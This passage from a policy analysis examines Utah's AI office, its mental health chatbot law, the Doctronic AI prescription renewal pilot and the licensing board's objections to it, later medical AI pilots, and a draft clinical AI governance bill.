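The learning laboratory's first study is the best example so far of how research becomes law in Utah. Boyd presented its approach to legislators on 16 October 2024. The State of Utah's *Generative AI in Mental Health* (2024), the slides from that presentation, defines the default position, "observe and learn", as taking no action. If a problem becomes clear, the office first considers clarifying existing law and proposes new legislation only after that.

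The office began work on mental health on 1 July 2024. It spoke with hundreds of people, including clinicians, insurers, health systems and academics, reviewed the scientific literature, and surveyed licensed professionals. About 5% of Utah therapists reported that AI had harmed a client, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *2024 Year-end Accountability Report* (2024), which Busse and Boyd presented to legislators. This figure does not measure the share of clients harmed.

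Among the people consulted, clinicians tended to stress harm and professional risk, while people with experience of mental illness often stressed access and empowerment, according to the SCI Institute's *Utah Charts a New Path for Regulating Mental Health AI*, which summarises a paper by Boyd and the psychiatrist Nina de Lacy. Boyd said that talking to patients and parents, whom policymakers easily overlook, "deeply informed our perspective". In the literature, some tools were safe and effective and others were not. The conclusion in the October slides was that the state should require evidence comparable to that for other devices.

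The office proposed consumer protections on data, advertising and disclosure, including a requirement to put users' wellbeing ahead of engagement. It also wanted the state to clarify that therapists may use AI if they protect privacy, obtain consent and remain responsible for care. Finally, it proposed a duty of care for developers whose products do work like a therapist's, and a safe harbour protecting them from unlicensed practice laws and certain negligence claims. To qualify for the safe harbour, a developer might have to follow clinical best practices, have humans oversee the product until it had established that the product was safe, monitor bad outcomes and undergo a third-party audit.

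House Bill 452, which took effect on 7 May 2025, followed the first proposal closely. The Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) prohibits a company from selling users' health information or what they type, and allows sharing only in limited cases. The company may not use their conversations to target advertising for other products. The chatbot must disclose that it is AI before first use, when the user returns after more than seven days, and whenever the user asks. The state can fine a company up to $2,500 per violation.

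The second proposal mostly became advice. In April 2025 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the Division of Professional Licensing issued a guidance letter, *Best Practices for the Use of Artificial Intelligence by Mental Health Therapists*.

The Utah State Legislature narrowed the third proposal, creating an affirmative defence, which the company itself has to prove, instead of a broad safe harbour. The defence applies to administrative and civil claims under the licensing laws, but not to negligence. To use it, the company must have filed a written safety policy with the state and followed it. The policy must cover 15 procedures, including the involvement of licensed therapists, responses to acute danger and regular testing. The proposed third-party audit became "regular, objective reviews", which can be internal. The bill contains no general duty of care, and putting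 wellbeing ahead of engagement became part of the optional policy.

Testing under the policy must ensure that the chatbot poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed human. Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute told MultiState's *Utah's Measured Approach to Mental Health AI* (2025) that this was one of his favourite provisions in any legislation, because policymakers often demand perfection from AI. But the two risks are hard to compare without good data on harm in ordinary therapy. *Governing AI for Mental Health*, a 2026 critique, objects that the defence makes the clinical safeguards essentially voluntary and does not define meaningful clinical involvement. The criticism is fair, because a company that sees little risk of a licensing case has little reason to file a policy, and the literature review had called for evidence of safety from everyone.

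The research behind this law consisted of consultation, a survey and a literature review. The ElizaChat pilot almost certainly did not supply the evidence for it. In July 2024, before any pilot existed, Fierce Healthcare's *Utah's new AI Office zeroes in on generative AI in mental healthcare* reported that a draft bill was expected by the end of the year. Boyd presented the proposals nearly seven weeks before the state announced the agreement, and they were almost the same in the year-end report. Negotiations with ElizaChat may still have helped the office understand the licensing problem.

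Consultation was a reasonable way to find out that therapists were unsure of their duties and that users worried about their data. But House Bill 452 is evidence for the learning laboratory, not the sandbox, because Utah could have produced the same law without granting relief to any company. The law even reduced the need for relief in one respect, since a company that files a suitable policy now has a lasting defence against the kind of claim that worried ElizaChat.

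### Who supervises, and who takes part

The AI office recruits companies, negotiates their agreements and then audits the companies. Its department also publicises the agreements, and Busse called the one with ElizaChat "a significant step forward" when it had barely begun. The office has reasons to overlook problems, because a failed pilot would reflect badly on its judgement. In medicine and dentistry, the regulator that co-signs the agreement also belongs to the same department.

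The office responds that many others see its work. Outside clinicians review proposals, the licensing boards comment on them, anyone can read the signed agreements, and the legislature receives a report every year. The office also says it verifies companies' key figures. These are real safeguards, especially publication, which lets critics check the terms themselves. But the outside reviewers only advise, and the office approves the third-party evaluators. The office also had only five full-time staff in January 2026, which is few for an office that must vet, negotiate and audit in several professions while studying AI policy. Requiring it to publish its audits would help more than adding another adviser.

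Another weakness in the evidence is that companies volunteer. Those that apply probably expect to do well, and the office told the Supreme Court committee that it puts significant effort into vetting them and building relationships before admitting them. This is good for safety, but a tool that works for a carefully chosen company under monthly review may work less well when a permanent law opens the market to everyone.

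The office can reduce this problem by approaching companies itself. The legislature can also write a pilot's safeguards into the permanent rule, so that later entrants work under similar conditions. To do that, the state needs to know which safeguards were effective, and it may not be able to learn this from a pilot with one company and no comparison group.

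## The medical pilots and the dispute with the licensing board

Doctronic runs the first and most disputed of Utah's medical AI pilots. The company offers an online AI health assistant and sells video visits with doctors. In Utah its AI also renews prescriptions. When a patient has no refills left on a medicine, the AI assesses whether a pharmacy should supply more, which a doctor or another licensed prescriber would normally decide. Boyd and Doctronic's chief executive signed the agreement on 23 October 2025, and its 12-month term began the next day with the last signature. The Utah Department of Commerce announced the agreement on 6 January 2026 in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026).

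The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the signed contract despite its title, grants the strongest kind of relief. It lets the AI authorise renewals, and the Division of Professional Licensing promises not to enforce the rules on unlicensed practice while Doctronic keeps to the terms. The division also promises not to pursue clinicians for unprofessional conduct if their only role in a renewal is as the named prescriber.

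### How a renewal works

Suppose a patient takes lisinopril, a common blood pressure medicine, and has run out of refills. Under the contract, the renewal goes through these steps:

1. The patient opens a free account, reads a notice that they are dealing with AI, and proves their identity through an outside service.
2. The patient uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the medicine and dose and matches the name to the patient.
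3. Doctronic checks Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah.
4. The AI asks why the patient takes the medicine, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and blood tests.
5. The AI applies clinical guidelines. It either approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It cannot change the dose or start a new medicine.
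6. In the first phase, a physician must approve the renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. The pharmacist can see that it came from an AI and can refer it back to a Doctronic physician.

Patients can ask for a human at any point, and can renew only a limited number of times before seeing a clinician. A renewal costs $4, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now* by the law firm Dinsmore.

The AI can handle only the medicines on the pilot's formulary, an approved list of about 190 entries with no controlled substances. It includes vitamins and allergy tablets, but also antidepressants, diabetes medicines and blood thinners, and a mistake with a blood thinner can cause serious bleeding.

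### From full review to sampling

The contract reduces human review in three phases. A physician approves every renewal in advance for the first 250 patients. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards. After that, they review 5–10% of renewals each month, and the cases the AI escalated are analyzed quarterly.

Doctronic must report concordance, the share of cases in which the AI and the reviewing physician reach the same decision. The contract doesn't set a concordance rate the AI must reach before it moves on.

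Accounts of the 250-case threshold differ because the state changed it. KSL reported 250 patients, which matches the signed text. Dinsmore described 250 renewals in each drug class, followed by sampling of about 10%, and left out the middle phase. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since confirmed that each group of medicines now advances separately, after 250 filled prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval.

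The change is an improvement because, under the original rule, most of the 250 patients could have been taking blood pressure tablets, and the AI could then have started renewing blood thinners after hardly any tests on those drugs. The contract sorts its formulary into at least nine classes. If those classes are the groups, physicians would have to approve at least 2,250 renewals before the whole formulary could leave phase one.

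Even so, 250 cases is a small sample for detecting rare harms. If physicians found no serious errors in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, using the rule of thumb that the 95% upper limit is three divided by the number of cases.

### Busse's defence of the AI

In her KSL interview during the 2026 session, Busse said the AI "would probably be more thorough than what (physicians) do" because "it asks questions a doctor often doesn't".

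The comparison with ordinary practice is fair, because many prescription renewals get little attention. In its *Policy Memorandum* of 6 May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy described clinics where a covering clinician works through a queue of requests with limited review of each one, though it admitted that national data are thin. Utah pharmacists can already supply an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. An AI that asks the same questions every time may well catch a side effect that a hurried doctor misses.

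But an AI that asks more questions does not necessarily have more information about the patient. Doctronic may have only the patient's answers and a prescription record, while the patient's regular doctor may have kidney tests, blood pressure readings and a specialist's note stopping the medicine. Busse cited no study comparing the two, at least in KSL's account, and the state had no robust evidence of benefit when it reported on the pilot that spring.

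### The board's letter and the state's reply

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the AI office to suspend the pilot immediately, pending further discussion. Eight of the signatories were physicians and three were physician assistants. They supported exploring AI in medicine, but argued that each refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust doses safely and check for side effects and new drug interactions. Without that review, they warned, patients might stay on outdated treatment for months or years. They also objected that they had learned of the agreement only after the system went live.

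Mark Steinagel, the director of the Utah Division of Professional Licensing, and Boyd refused the next day in the division's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Busse's name is on the letterhead, but she did not sign. Boyd and Steinagel wrote that a physician was still approving every renewal and that the state could modify or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks.

This dealt reasonably well with the immediate danger, because the AI cannot send out a bad renewal on its own as long as a physician approves every one. But the protection depends on how carefully physicians review each renewal, and the reply included no figures on how often they overruled the AI.

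The reply did not settle the board's main objection, which matters most in the later phases. Boyd and Steinagel wrote that the AI's assessment "mirrors human clinical decision-making", but the pilot is meant to test whether the AI can do this.

They said that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and prompted many changes. But they did not explain why the board was not among the reviewers, though the state had ten weeks between signing the agreement and announcing it. They promised to involve the board more, and invited it to review data from the pilot and comment on future proposals. In a footnote, they also complained that the board should have acted through a public meeting, which may be correct but has no bearing on patient safety.

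The board had also blamed "financial motivations". Boyd and Steinagel answered that the state had no stake in any company and did not promote one. The January announcement of a "groundbreaking partnership", which quoted Doctronic's executives, made the claim about promotion harder to accept. But the board's letter offered no evidence that money had influenced the decision.

The AI office gave a better answer in its May memorandum. It conceded that missing records matter most in treating chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers. It rejected a strict requirement for access to patients' health records, partly because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, and record the reasons of any who declined.

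The memorandum also proposed removing flecainide, a medicine for irregular heartbeat, after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had raised concerns about several drugs. For blood thinners, it proposed screening questions, regular physician visits and current laboratory results. But the office also wrote in the memorandum that the formulary already excluded drugs needing routine laboratory monitoring, which seems inconsistent with requiring laboratory results for blood thinners. The state's earlier reviewers had allowed flecainide, so the proposal to remove it supports the board's complaint that the state should have consulted the board before launch.

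### Outside criticism and federal law

The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) backed the board on 13 May. It warned that physicians under pressure to work quickly may approve whatever the AI recommends, and asked for records of when they override it. It also objected that the published evidence for such systems came largely from simulations and from the companies. Doctronic's proposal to the state cited a study of 500 urgent-care video visits in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. The company's chief executive and a co-founder were among the study's authors. The study also covered urgent care, which is a different task from renewing a long-term medicine.

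The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, made the best argument against relying on concordance. It wrote on 25 June that agreement with physicians does not by itself show that an AI is safe to use on its own. It said researchers should also check whether the AI misses important problems, wrongly denies renewals or works less well for some groups of patients. The college noted that reviewers had rejected some renewals the AI approved, or had needed more information first.

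In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, published in JAMA Health Forum in March 2026, Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford University, expected the pilot to become one of the first large deployments of an autonomous AI system in medicine. The AI office lists Mello among its healthcare advisers. Public Citizen cites her analysis for the concern that AI companies protect themselves by contract while patients struggle to get the records they would need to find out what went wrong. Doctronic's terms of service contained such protections. According to the May memorandum, they stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The AI office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot.

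Public Citizen cites Mello and other scholars, who argue that autonomous prescribing software is probably a medical device under federal law, which would bring it under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Federal drug law also requires a prescription from a practitioner licensed to administer the medicine. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy answers that every order carries a licensed physician's name, because a physician either approved it or set the protocol that the AI follows. That answer is convincing in phase one but much less so in phase three, when most patients would get a renewal that no physician had looked at.

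The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). This makes the pilot workable, but the agency could change its position.

### What the results cover

About three months after launch, the state updated the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office had received two monthly reports, and neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had analysed the cases where its AI and the clinicians disagreed, and rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. An outside red team found potential weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

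The AI office later gave the board a more favourable summary in the State of Utah's slides *Healthcare AI*. According to the slides, clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and the AI generally erred on the side of caution. These results are encouraging, but the slides give neither the agreement rate nor the number of cases, and the spring update has no case count either. The agreement rate could also be higher if the reviewers saw the AI's recommendation before they made up their minds.

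Much of this evidence came from Doctronic, although the office says it verifies key figures and, according to the slides, an independent evaluation had begun. The absence of reported incidents is also weak evidence of safety while numbers are unknown and a physician screens every renewal. A State of Utah presentation on AI in medicine lists the lack of standard reporting for near misses and adverse events as a regulatory gap.

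No published results appear to cover renewals sent to a pharmacy without a physician's prior approval. The pilot was still in phase one on 4 November 2026, according to *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026). Doctronic's page *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary* nevertheless advertises authority to renew prescriptions "without a physician in the loop", which misleads patients about current practice by describing what the contract may eventually allow.

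### Changes since April and the end of the first term

Besides changing the threshold, the state has removed flecainide and butalbital, a barbiturate used in headache tablets, from Doctronic's formulary. The board has set up an AI working group that meets regularly with the office and comments on proposals. In October 2026 the state announced outside evaluators and new pilots (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). These changes partly address the board's complaint about consultation, but its role is still only advisory.

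Doctronic's first term ended in October 2026. Tanner's November report and an account from 1 December both describe the pilot as still running, so the state has probably extended it. But neither mentions an extension, and the office does not appear to have announced one.

### The later pilots

The state has added four more medical pilots:

| Company | What its AI does | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
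| Legion Health | Renews psychiatric medicines, such as common antidepressants | No controlled substances, benzodiazepines or antipsychotics |
| August AI | Renews existing prescriptions | No new medicines, dose changes or controlled substances |
| Nolla Health | Diagnoses acne and issues new prescriptions | Adults only; medicines applied to the skin; no severe acne, pregnancy or breastfeeding |
| Expect Fitness | Screens symptoms and plans pelvic floor therapy | Conservative exercises and related care tools |

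Legion's contract has the numerical standards that Doctronic's lacks. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, a physician must approve the first 250 requests and agree with the AI on more than 98% of them. Reviewers check the next 1,000 afterwards, and agreement must exceed 99%. That allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. The AI must hand a case to a human if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, pregnancy or severe side effects. But urgent cases can take up to "24 business hours" to reach a clinician's queue, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. If that means working hours, a suicidal patient could wait three working days.

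Utah approved pilots from August AI, Nolla and Expect Fitness in October 2026. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that all three could eventually operate without human review. Nolla's goes furthest, because its AI starts treatment instead of continuing a doctor's plan. At first, two independent physicians must approve every prescription. To move past this stage, the AI must reach at least 95% concordance over hundreds of cases and catch every case that its exclusion rules should stop. The concordance standard is lower than Legion's, but mistakes in choosing acne cream are usually less dangerous than mistakes with psychiatric medicine.

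The state also signed contracts with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and others to test tools and report back, according to Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). The AI office had asked the board to help it evaluate about 40 more proposals.

### The draft clinical AI bill

On 24 November 2026 the AI office and Representative Dave Shallenberger posted draft language for the 2027 session under the title "Clinical Artificial Intelligence Governance". The office calls it "not set in stone". Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) quotes its main provisions. They divide medical AI into three classes:

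- An assistive system drafts notes or suggests a diagnosis, but takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides.
- A directive system follows an approved protocol and acts first, and a provider reviews the action later.
- An integrated autonomous system can make a diagnosis, give treatment or prescribe with no meaningful review.

A review counts as meaningful only if a licensed provider judges the particular output for the particular patient before the patient receives it, and has the power to change or refuse it. Checking a sample of outputs does not count, nor does merely confirming that the system ran or letting an output go ahead unless a clinician stops it. Review by a clinician who is overloaded, rushed or knows too little about the case does not count either.

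By this test, Doctronic's second and third phases would have no meaningful review. Even phase one would pass only if its physicians had enough time and information to judge each case, which is close to what Public Citizen asked for. Directive and autonomous systems could operate only under a regulatory mitigation agreement, so the draft would not permanently legalise AI prescribing without prior review. Doctronic would need another change in the law once its agreement reached the three-year limit. The legislature would also have to extend or replace the Artificial Intelligence Policy Act to keep such agreements available after July 2027.

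The malpractice rules protect clinicians more than companies. Using AI, or choosing not to, would not by itself breach the standard of care. If a clinician acted on a wrong output and nothing the system showed could reasonably have revealed the error, a court would presume that the clinician had met the standard. A patient could overturn that presumption by showing that a reasonable provider would have caught the error. The presumption would not protect the hospital or the developer.

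If a system acts before a clinician reviews its output, whoever controls it could face a malpractice claim as a health care provider. The developer counts as controlling it, as does anyone who can in practice configure or disable it, which could include a hospital. The patient could recover the full amount from any one of them, and no mitigation agreement could waive malpractice liability.

The presumption may give clinicians a reason to follow the AI. Nonalgorithmic cites a Brown University study in which 652 adults judged a case about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. The share who sided with the patient was 56.3% when no AI was involved and 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed. A jury may therefore be harsher on a clinician who overrules a correct AI, while the presumption would initially favor one who follows an incorrect AI.
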